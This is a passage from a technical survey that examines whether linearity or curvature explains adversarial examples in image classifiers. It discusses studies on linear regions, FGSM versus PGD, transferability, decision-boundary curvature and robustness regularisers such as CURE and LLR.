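Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to locate every linear region on a line between two images. The input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that simple arithmetic gives. The first layer is exactly linear between neighboring crossing points, so the same calculation can be repeated on each of these pieces for the next layer, and then for each later layer up to the logits.

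Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to lines from test images to their FGSM examples and found that the lines passed through many regions. In one comparison of normally trained networks, the FGSM lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as random lines did, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. They wrote that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, which they took to be that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same region.

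Goodfellow and colleagues' argument requires only that the slope be nearly constant. Many linear regions can share nearly the same slope, as they do in the random ReLU networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied.

Another experiment by Sotoudeh and Thakur shows how different the two properties are. They averaged the gradient along the line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 photograph, which is the basis of a method for explaining a network's answers. An exact average needs one gradient per region. They then counted how many evenly spaced gradients it took to get within 5% of the exact average, leaving out cases that needed more than 1,000.

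| CNN | Linear regions on the line | Evenly spaced gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 223 |

The large network has almost four times as many regions as the medium one, and in each network a small fraction of the gradients is enough, so the slopes of neighbouring regions must be related, or their differences must largely cancel. But one gradient is far from enough over this distance. The line is much longer than an attack. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image is 27.7 from a black one in the 2-norm, while a perturbation bounded by 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. At the same density of regions, an attack would cross about 160 of them in the small network and nearly 900 in the large one.

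Patel and Montúfar later proved a bound connecting the density of regions with a network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes across the input space. This might help relate regions to robustness, but total variation depends on how steep the function is, and a linear function can also be steep.

### How wrong is the tangent?

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough for the linear explanation, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the FGSM line, giving more weight to regions that cover more of the line. The average error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the tangent is a poor approximation.

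This is a much better argument than the number of regions, but it concerns the whole gradient, and the change in margin along a perturbation depends only on the gradient's component in that direction. Suppose the gradient keeps its original component along the perturbation and gains a perpendicular one two and a half times as long as the original gradient. The error is then 250%, yet the margin falls exactly as the tangent predicts. An attacker who takes several steps could, however, turn and exploit the new component. A gradient that grows to three and a half times its length without turning also has an error of 250%, and it makes the attack more effective than predicted.

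If the gradient is taken from the loss, as in FGSM, some of the error may also arise because the loss gets steeper as the probabilities of the wrong classes rise, even in an exactly linear network. With two classes, the gradient becomes fifty times as long when the wrong class's probability rises from 1% to 50%. The logits are a fairer test of linearity because they lack this effect.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) divided the path from each original image to its adversarial example into 100 equal steps and compared the logits along it with their tangents at the original image. In the plotted examples, the logits stayed close to the tangents, though they did not change in perfectly straight lines. The logits looked less linear on images that were hard to attack.

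Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changed, relative to its initial length, for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It changed very little in random directions, but small changes accumulated over successive steps in the direction of the gradient. The average total change was nearly the same for both datasets, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixel values. The researchers treat this as evidence for near-linearity, because the change did not grow with the number of pixels. But the ImageNet perturbations were only half as large per pixel, so the gradient there changed about twice as fast for a given change in brightness.

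These networks were among the most robust available, and the one for ImageNet was a vision transformer. Adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer regions on the same lines in robustly trained networks than in normally trained ones. We therefore can't assume that logits and tangents match as closely in the fragile CNNs that the linear explanation was meant to cover.

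Melamed and colleagues put near-linearity to practical use in choosing which wrong class to attack. The standard test suite, AutoAttack, aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In a linear classifier, though, the easiest class to reach in the 2-norm is the one with the smallest value of

$$\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_j\|},$$

which is the distance to the tie between the two classes. A class with a low logit can be an easy target if its logit rises quickly. In two ImageNet examples on which AutoAttack failed, the class that worked had only the 18th and the 52nd highest logit.

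With targets chosen by this ratio, a many-step attack matched every AutoAttack success on nine robust networks and usually found a few more, using about a fifth of the computation on ImageNet. For the vision transformer, robust accuracy fell from 59.90% to 59.84%. The gradient at the original image therefore helps predict where the attack will end. However, the method requires only a good ranking of the classes, and the attack recomputes the gradient at each of its 100 steps.

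### One step against many

If a network were close to linear over the whole bound, repeated steps would find few errors that a single step misses. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, report results for both kinds of attack on a normally trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. At $\epsilon=0.03$, close to the usual 8/255, single-step FGSM fooled the network on 66.68% of the images. A many-step version fooled it on 99.96%, so the single step missed about a third of the errors.

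The gap between FGSM and PGD also appears in more recent work. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, attacked ResNet50, VGG19 and Inception V3, and PGD lowered the accuracy of the undefended networks more than FGSM did. When they compressed the images or reduced their bit depth as a defence, accuracy was about 20% under FGSM and about 10% under PGD. PGD has some advantage over FGSM even on an exactly linear network with many classes, so the size of the gap does not directly measure non-linearity.

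An identity in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) helps to explain what repeated steps gain and lose. If $u_t$ is the movement in step $t$, the squared length of the whole movement is

$$\Big\|\sum_t u_t\Big\|^2=\sum_t\|u_t\|^2+2\sum_{s<t}u_s\cdot u_t .$$

Twenty equal steps move the image twenty times as far as one step if they all go in the same direction, but only about 4.5 times as far if each is perpendicular to all the others. An attack that follows a turning gradient therefore covers less distance, and repeated steps help only if the new directions are better than the old one.

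In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded how the gradient changes direction during PGD on small CNNs trained on Fashion-MNIST. The attack started from a random point and took 20 steps, each a quarter of the bound. The normally trained network classified 91.6% of the images correctly before the attack and none after it. On the recorded paths with $\epsilon=0.1$, most of its failures came immediately after the first step, which changed each pixel by at most 0.025. A few images may have failed because of the random starting point, which could shift a pixel by up to 0.1.

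Successive gradients in this network were moderately aligned at first and became less so as the attack went on. Much of the change in gradient direction therefore happened after the network had already made its error. In a fragile network, the nearest error can be much closer than the bound, so measuring over the whole bound may make the network look less linear than it is over the distance to that error.

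Durgule's two adversarially trained networks show that steadier gradients do not always mean greater robustness. The network trained with $\epsilon=0.1$ had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 between successive gradients at the first step, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The network trained with $\epsilon=0.2$ had a similarity of only 0.20, but it was 68.2% accurate under attacks with $\epsilon=0.2$, while the first was only 8.4% accurate. Durgule suggests that the second network's loss surface may be flatter. Where a function is almost flat, its gradient is tiny and can change direction without much effect on the output, so a low cosine similarity does not mean that the tangent is far from the function.

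### Changing the weights to test for linearity

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate linearity in controlled experiments. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights meant to weaken the effect of linearity, and attacked them with FGSM. The networks' confidence under attack differed clearly, but their accuracy curves kept crossing. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to the high confidence of wrong answers, but that the experiment did not show that it directly causes the errors.

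However, weight decay is a doubtful proxy for linearity, because smaller weights make a network's outputs less sensitive to its input without making the network less linear. As with a linear classifier, halving every weight of a ReLU network without biases only shrinks the logits, which lowers the network's confidence but leaves its answers unchanged. Separate confidence curves and overlapping accuracy curves are therefore roughly what one would expect if weight decay mostly rescaled the logits, whether or not linearity causes the errors.

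They then replaced softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1, with a separate probability for each class. Confidence under attack fell again, while accuracy was higher for weak attacks and lower for strong ones. In a third experiment, they removed both suspected causes at once, using two kinds of output layer without linear weights. These networks were more accurate under FGSM than ordinary ones, with either convolutional or fully connected layers underneath, and their confidence fell as the attack grew stronger.

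The third result fits an earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues of a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. The network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. A non-linear output layer evidently makes a network less confident far from familiar images. It is less certain whether the layer also moves the nearest error further from the original image, because Li and colleagues deliberately used only FGSM, a weak attack. An output layer that flattens the gradient can make a single-step attack fail even when a stronger attack could still find errors nearby.

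### Ignoring the ReLUs improves the attack

Near-linearity might also explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and to an RBF network. When the maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain all the shared mistakes.

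Larger CNNs seem to have less in common with each other. When Luo and colleagues used only barely visible perturbations, the ImageNet networks' top-five accuracy was 10% to 20% under perturbations made for the same network and, in the worst case, 40% to 60% under perturbations made for a different CNN.

Guo and colleagues tested the linearity hypothesis by making the source network more linear. They removed all the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it. Adversarial examples made with the altered network transferred to other networks better than those made with the original. The improvement was largest after a short period of retraining and shrank with longer retraining, but it did not disappear.

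They then found that they could leave the network as it was and change only the gradient. Their method, linear backpropagation, runs the image through the network normally but computes the gradient as if the ReLUs in the later layers were absent. In the formula for $J(x)$, this means deleting the diagonal matrices $\Phi$ from layer $k$ onwards:

$$\tilde J(x)=W^{L}W^{L-1}\cdots W^{k}\,\Phi^{k-1}W^{k-1}\cdots\Phi^{1}W^{1}.$$

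*A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) extends the method to the gradients used to train a network. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which Guo and colleagues' attacks succeeded at $\epsilon=0.03$, against VGG-19 itself and against a network of a different design, a wide ResNet.

| Gradient used | VGG-19, one step | Wide ResNet, one step | VGG-19, many steps | Wide ResNet, many steps |
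|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.68% | 39.52% | 99.96% | 64.32% |
| Late ReLUs removed, no retraining | 45.00% | 28.70% | 90.86% | 76.70% |
| Late ReLUs removed, best retraining | 82.28% | 55.38% | 99.66% | 91.36% |
| Linear backpropagation | 92.50% | 55.64% | 100.00% | 91.60% |

Across five other networks, linear backpropagation raised the average success of the many-step attack from 51.53% to 78.38%.

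The first column bears most directly on linearity. On an exactly linear network, the ordinary and altered gradients would be identical. On VGG-19, the altered gradient works better, even though it is not the true gradient at the original image. One step along it succeeds on 92.50% of the images, so a single step in a different direction is enough for most of the images on which ordinary FGSM failed. This is probably because the ordinary gradient ignores every unit that is off at the original image, including those that the perturbation switches on. The network may therefore follow a straight trend over the distance of the attack, while its exact slope at any one point is a noisy estimate of that trend.

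Guo and colleagues describe the linear hypothesis as only "partially verified". They altered only the later layers, and skipping more ReLUs did not always improve transfer, because a less accurate source network has gradients unlike those of its targets. The gains in transfer also depend on what two networks share, so they do not directly measure how close either network is to its own linear approximation.

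*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains the gains through interactions between the pixel changes in a perturbation. Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper derives that, for a simplified attack with infinitely many tiny steps, linear backpropagation produces weaker interactions than an ordinary many-step attack. An exactly linear function has no interactions, so this explanation is close to the linear one. On this account, a perturbation whose parts add up is more likely to fool a second network than one that relies on combinations specific to the first.

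## Does a curved decision boundary bring errors closer?

If a network's slope changes between an image and an adversarial example, the nearest error may be closer than the tangent at the image predicts, or in another direction. Explanations based on non-linearity came before the linear one. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around an image almost never finds. These errors might be extremely rare but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so nearly every test image would have one nearby.

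Tanay and Griffin developed the analogy by describing a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it that the classifier gets wrong. Tanay and Griffin asked why training would produce such a strange rule and how the pockets would form.

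The analogy can't be literally true. The logits of a CNN are continuous, so an image with a positive margin has to move some distance before the margin reaches zero. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation, with factors between 2.75 and 11. The product of these bounds, leaving aside the normalisation layers, is about 790,000. This is far too loose to guarantee useful robustness, but it rules out errors at arbitrarily small distances.

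Small, scattered pockets remain possible, but if they were typical, a longer perturbation in the same direction should often carry the image out the far side. Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the perturbations for three fully connected MNIST networks from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel. Every lengthened perturbation still fooled the network it was designed for. Networks trained on entirely different digits misclassified between 22% and 50% of these perturbed images, but at most 2.8% of images with random noise of the same size.

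Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, looked for islands of error more directly. They took pairs of images to which CaffeNet, an ImageNet CNN, gave the same label, and searched for a path between them on which the label never changed. In some pairs both images were ordinary photographs, and in others one was a picture of something else, or pure noise, perturbed to get the same label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and always found a path, on average 0.01% longer than a straight line. An image perturbed to be classified as a puma therefore seems to lie in the same region as real photographs of pumas.

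They checked closely spaced points on each path, so they could have missed a very narrow gap, and a connected region can still be thin. But *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reported a similar result, with 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships staying within the "ship" class. It also reported that the distance to the boundary along the direction given by the tangent was often close to the shortest distance found.

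### How curvature shortens the distance

A network can be curved without having pockets. Suppose that the margin falls along some direction as

$$m(r)=1-r-\tfrac12\nu r^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the distance moved and $\nu$ (nu) is the curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens. The units are chosen so that the margin and the slope both start at 1. The tangent always predicts an error at $r=1$, but the margin actually reaches zero at

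$$r=\frac{\sqrt{1+2\nu}-1}{\nu}.$$

The distance to the error is 1 with no curvature, 0.62 with $\nu=2$, and 0.36 with $\nu=10$. Negative curvature moves the error farther away, to 1.38 at $\nu=-0.4$. Below $\nu=-0.5$, the margin stops shrinking before it reaches zero, so there is no error in that direction.

The general version comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be its gradient, $c$ the rise in loss that causes an error, and $\nu$ the curvature in the most curved direction. The nearest error is then at least

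$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

away in the 2-norm, and exactly this far if the gradient points in the most curved direction. For a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between those two directions was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With that much alignment and $g$ and $c$ equal to 1, the theorem places the nearest error between 0.62 and 0.81 for $\nu=2$, and between 0.36 and 0.41 for $\nu=10$.

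Curvature has less effect on images that start close to an error. If the margin in the first example were 0.01 instead of 1, the tangent would place the error at a distance of 0.01, and the true distance would be 0.0095 even with $\nu=10$. Many ImageNet photographs are roughly this close to an error, judging by how steadily the error rates measured by Cubuk and colleagues rose at very small $\epsilon$.

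The second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are exactly zero inside a linear region, which complicates measuring $\nu$, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a short distance apart to capture the changes between regions. But they measured the curvature of the loss, and the loss is curved even when the logits are linear. In an exactly linear network with two classes, all of this curvature lies along the gradient, and the decision boundary is flat. Large curvature in the loss therefore doesn't by itself show that the boundary bends.

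### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two CNNs, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). At each point they calculated the boundary's curvature in every direction along its surface. The curvature in one direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend. It is positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it curves away.

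Most of the curvatures were close to zero, but a few directions were clearly curved, more of them negatively than positively. A boundary that is flat in nearly every direction also fits the earlier finding that random noise has to be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the shortest attack.

Curvature at the nearest boundary point affects how far the image must move in other directions to reach the boundary, but not its distance to that point. Suppose the nearest error is at distance 1. An image that moves parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but if the boundary curves round the image with a radius of 10, the same movement crosses it after a distance of 4.4. If the boundary curves away from the image, the movement doesn't cross it.

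Because negative curvature is prevalent, errors in many directions are further away than they would be if the boundary were flat. Some of this curvature probably comes from measuring at the boundary point nearest to the image. The nearest point on a wavy surface is usually on a bulge towards the image, and such bulges have negative curvature.

The few strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, an earlier version of the same study, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) collected 200 of these shared directions from 100 training images. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise inside the space these directions span than to noise outside it. Adversarial perturbations also lay more within this space than random noise did. The part inside it had 0.64 of the perturbation's length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared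 with 0.25 for random noise.

Lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so these figures correspond to 41%, 36% and 6% of the squared length. The shared curved directions are therefore heavily over-represented in adversarial perturbations, but most of each perturbation lies outside them.

### One perturbation for many images

Shared directions matter most for universal perturbations, each of which changes the label of most images. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar pattern, which they added to every 3 and subtracted from every 7. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea from linear classifiers to networks whose boundary is flat near each image. If the directions to the nearest errors all lie in a space of $m$ dimensions, there is a pattern of length proportional to $\sqrt m$ that, either added or subtracted, fools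 the network on most images.

In a linear classifier with ten classes, $m$ is at most 9. In trained CNNs, the directions to the nearest errors spread over more dimensions than that, and the flat model allows only longer perturbations than the ones that actually work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore turned to curvature. They assumed that, for almost every image, the boundary curves round the image in nearly all directions of some shared $m$-dimensional space. If the nearest error is at distance 1 and $\kappa$ (kappa) measures the curvature, a single perturbation of length

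$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

fools the network on all but a share $\delta$ of the images, apart from a small allowance for directions that aren't curved. With $\kappa=0.01$, $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the length is about 34. Random noise would need a length of about 55 to reach a flat boundary in an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The proof also suggests a way to construct perturbations, because most random vectors from the shared space should work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated this space for LeNet from 100 training images and drew random vectors from it. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. Perturbations from the best version of the space, which had few dimensions, changed the label of nearly 85% of unseen images. An earlier search algorithm achieved a comparable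 rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Under the flat model, one would instead draw random vectors from the space of nearest-error directions, but these did worse.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that large curvature, rather than linearity or flatness, causes vulnerability to universal perturbations. The experiment supports this, but universal perturbations are much longer than those designed for a single image. If random noise has to be 55 times as long as the shortest attack, a universal perturbation a fifth as long as the noise is still 11 times as long as that attack. Curvature could matter mainly at that distance, and the boundary could still be nearly flat near the closest error.

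### The directions a network uses to classify

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied what else the curved directions do. They repeated the curvature analysis separately for each class, moved images along the resulting directions and recorded the logits. In NiN, one direction was a faint diamond-striped pattern that made the network classify almost any CIFAR-10 image as a frog. Both adding and subtracting the pattern raised the "frog" logit.

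A linear score would rise on one side and fall on the other, so the curves are clear evidence of non-linearity along such directions. But they had nearly the same shape for different images, and shifted up or down depending on the rest of the image. The network came close to adding the pattern's contribution to that of everything else, though neither had to be linear. One side of such a curve may also be almost straight over the short distance of an attack.

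Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. The networks often needed only a fairly small number of the most curved directions to classify most images about as well as before, while the flattest directions contributed little. Several kinds of adversarial perturbation also lay mostly along these curved directions. An attack confined to directions of little use for classification needed much larger perturbations.

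This coupling makes it hard to defend a network by discarding the vulnerable directions. In one test, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy on clean images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations designed for the original network changed only 41.65% of the labels instead of all of them. But perturbations five times as long changed 74.80%, and those ten times as long changed 88.30%. The average length of even the longest perturbations was only about 1.5% of the photographs' average length.

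Curvature need not be the cause of these results. A linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, also relies on the direction in which it is most vulnerable, the direction of $w$. Jetley and colleagues recovered equally useful directions without measuring curvature, by combining perturbations from DeepFool, an attack that uses only gradients. They also noticed that the logits tend to be steep over a wide range in the directions where they are strongly curved. This is expected if a logit roughly follows a parabola, because a parabola's slope at a given distance from its turning point is proportional to its curvature. LeNet's sensitivity to noise in the curved directions may therefore come largely from steep slopes.

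### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared normally and adversarially trained versions of two CNNs, ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped the search at 50 perturbations per image, and every image reached that limit.

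Earlier searches of this kind clipped pixel values that fell outside the permitted range, which changes the direction of a perturbation. In a check on 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found that no pair of directions from an earlier method was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They therefore built the pixel limits into the search.

The distance to an error rose slowly from one direction to the next. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 versions when Paiton and colleagues applied perturbations up to a given 2-norm along only the first or only the tenth direction.

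| Maximum length | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

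In the normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions was enough to cause an error on every image. The perturbations became visible only beyond about the 50th direction, compared with about the 20th in the adversarially trained network.

Paiton and colleagues also tested the space between these directions. They drew 100 random mixtures of the first few directions, searched for the boundary along each, and repeated this with more and more directions. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added directions, mostly over the first few. The boundary usually stayed fairly close between the directions too, although it was sometimes much further away.

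If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, a mixture of two directions that each lead to a separate pocket would usually miss both, and the distance to the boundary would vary erratically between mixtures. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the pockets hypothesis, and their evidence is strong for the region they explored. However, they left out mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values, in some cases as many as 60% of the mixtures in the normally trained network. The omitted distances were probably longer than average.

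Smooth growth alone doesn't distinguish a curved boundary from a flat one, because typical distances to a flat boundary grow as the square root of the number of dimensions. The number of perpendicular directions that lead to errors is more informative. In an exactly linear network with ten classes, only nine independent directions affect the predicted class, so a perfect search would find at most nine. Paiton and colleagues' optimiser is approximate and could find a few more even if the network were linear, but it found 50. These led to only a handful of wrong classes, so the boundary with a single wrong class must often bend enough for the image to reach it in several perpendicular directions.

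### Is the curvature large enough?

To measure the curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images, ten directions for each, and versions of ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. These curvatures were clearly larger within the space of adversarial directions than within spaces of random directions, and larger near adversarial examples than on the boundary between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in all these places, though less so in random directions. A smaller check on the wide ResNet gave similar results, and the type of training mattered much more than the network's design or accuracy.

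Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formulas earlier studies used to measure curvature. On a sphere, every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius, but a formula like the one in Fawzi and colleagues' 2018 study was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. A closely related formula, which first rescales the gradient to length 1, had errors of exactly the size that one extra curvature of zero would cause, which would hardly matter among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The earlier description of a mostly flat boundary may therefore hold if the researchers rescaled their gradients, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the older results could be correct for the cases studied.

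In the new measurements, as in the old ones, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative in normally trained networks, so on average the boundary bends away from the image. Curvature helps to explain why there are errors in so many directions, but this average is no reason to think that curvature brings the nearest error closer.

Curvature of the margin along the path could still bring errors closer, and the table above shows roughly how much it would take. Interpolating between its rows gives a median distance to the nearest error of about 0.11 with normal training and 0.8 with adversarial training, roughly a sevenfold difference. Suppose both networks had the same margins and slopes at the images, and the adversarially trained one were exactly linear. In the quadratic example, the normally trained network would then need a curvature of $\nu=84$ to bring the error seven times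 closer, and its slope would become 13 times as steep on the way. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, the gradient only about doubled near the test images, and a slope that doubles on the way to the error shortens the distance by only a third.

Those gradients were of the loss and came from different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the sevenfold difference comes from slopes and margins. Adversarial training changes slopes and margins as well as curvature, so Paiton and colleagues' comparison can't separate their effects. Training methods that penalise curvature directly come closer to separating them.

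## Does making a network more linear make it more robust?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, and it usually makes them more linear too. This is the opposite of what one would expect if near-linearity made networks vulnerable. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a normally trained ResNet-18 and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial examples of CIFAR-10 photographs, which sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. The table gives the network's accuracy under attacks with a max-norm bound of 4/255.

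| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training only | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The retrained network is much harder to fool, and an attacker now gains little by taking more than one step. The linear explanation predicts that one step finds nearly all the errors, but this is true only after retraining, when the network is more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that linearity makes networks more robust, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed.

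### Slope and curvature

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, split the effect of a perturbation on the loss into two parts:

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

The gradient term is the change that the tangent predicts, and it depends on the slope at the image. The other term, $\gamma$ (gamma), is the tangent's largest error over all allowed perturbations, which is zero if the loss is exactly linear there. The bound guarantees safety only when both terms are small.

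Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and the attack moves it a distance of 1. If the margin falls linearly with a slope of 3, it drops by 3 and the network misclassifies the image. With a slope of 0.3, it drops by only 0.3 and the classification stays correct, although the network is just as linear as before. If this flatter network also has a curvature of 6 along the path, the margin drops by 3.3, whereas the gradient at the image alone would give a drop of only 0.3. Negative curvature slows the drop, which can protect an image.

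The linear explanation is about networks that are both linear and steep. Adversarial training penalises the damage that perturbations do, so it favours slopes that are small at the image and stay small throughout the perturbation bound, which also makes the network more linear there. The network still has to bend somewhere, but it can bend between the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' result therefore shows that linearity isn't harmful in itself, but not that ordinary networks fail for some reason other than steep slopes adding up over many pixels. Showing that would require changing slope and curvature separately.

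### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether the fall in curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. They designed a penalty, called CURE, that reduces curvature without training on adversarial examples. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $z$ points along the sign of the gradient, which tends to be a direction of high curvature, and $h$ is the length of the step. Training with this penalty for 20 epochs raised a normally trained ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a wide ResNet, accuracy was 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. The penalty also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

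A penalty on gradients could in principle make an attack fail through gradient masking, where the gradient stops pointing towards errors that are still nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this by attacking the wide ResNet with 100 steps of PGD, which left 41.1% accuracy, and with SPSA, an attack that does not need the network's gradient, which left 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. RobustBench, a public ranking that tests networks with AutoAttack, gives a CURE network with similar clean accuracy a robust accuracy of 38.50%, so most of the robustness was real.

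But CURE does not hold the slope of the loss fixed. If all of a network's loss gradients become half as long, the differences between them also halve, and the penalty falls to a quarter of its value even though the network is no more linear. Training can therefore reduce the penalty partly by flattening the loss.

### Keeping the loss close to its tangent

Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both terms of their bound. During training, it searches for the perturbation at which the tangent's error is largest. It then adds two terms to the loss, a multiple of that error and a multiple of the change the tangent predicts for the same perturbation.

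On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide ResNet trained with LLR classified 52.81% of images correctly under an attack aimed at each wrong class in turn, compared with 49.79% for the same design trained adversarially. The LLR network later scored almost the same under AutoAttack, 52.84%. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%, and LLR took 7 hours to train instead of 36. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6%.

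Qin and colleagues also trained networks without the slope term. Robust accuracy fell from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. They showed that, under reasonable approximations, a small $\gamma$ already forces the slope term to be small, so these results don't show that straightening a network is nearly enough to make it robust.

This is because the loss curves wherever the logits change a lot, even if the logits are exactly linear. Take a linear network with two classes and an image with a margin of 5. An attack that lowers the margin by 10 raises the loss by 5.0, while the tangent predicts a rise of only 0.07, an error of 4.9. If the network were ten times flatter, the same attack would lower the margin by 1, and the error would be 0.005. The penalty on this error falls about a thousandfold, although the logits are exactly linear in both cases. Keeping the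 *loss* linear therefore also keeps the logits flat, so neither LLR nor CURE can separate the effect of linearity from that of flatness.

### Changing slope and curvature separately

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. They divided the curvature of the loss by the length of its gradient, so that shrinking all the gradients would not count as making the loss more linear. They built a ResNet-18 whose parts limit this normalised curvature. Its activation function is smooth, with a learned sharpness that is penalised during training. Its convolutions and normalisation layers can stretch their inputs only by limited factors. They also trained networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient, with or without these changes.

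The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD with perturbations of 2-norm 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Average slope | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | At 0.1 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
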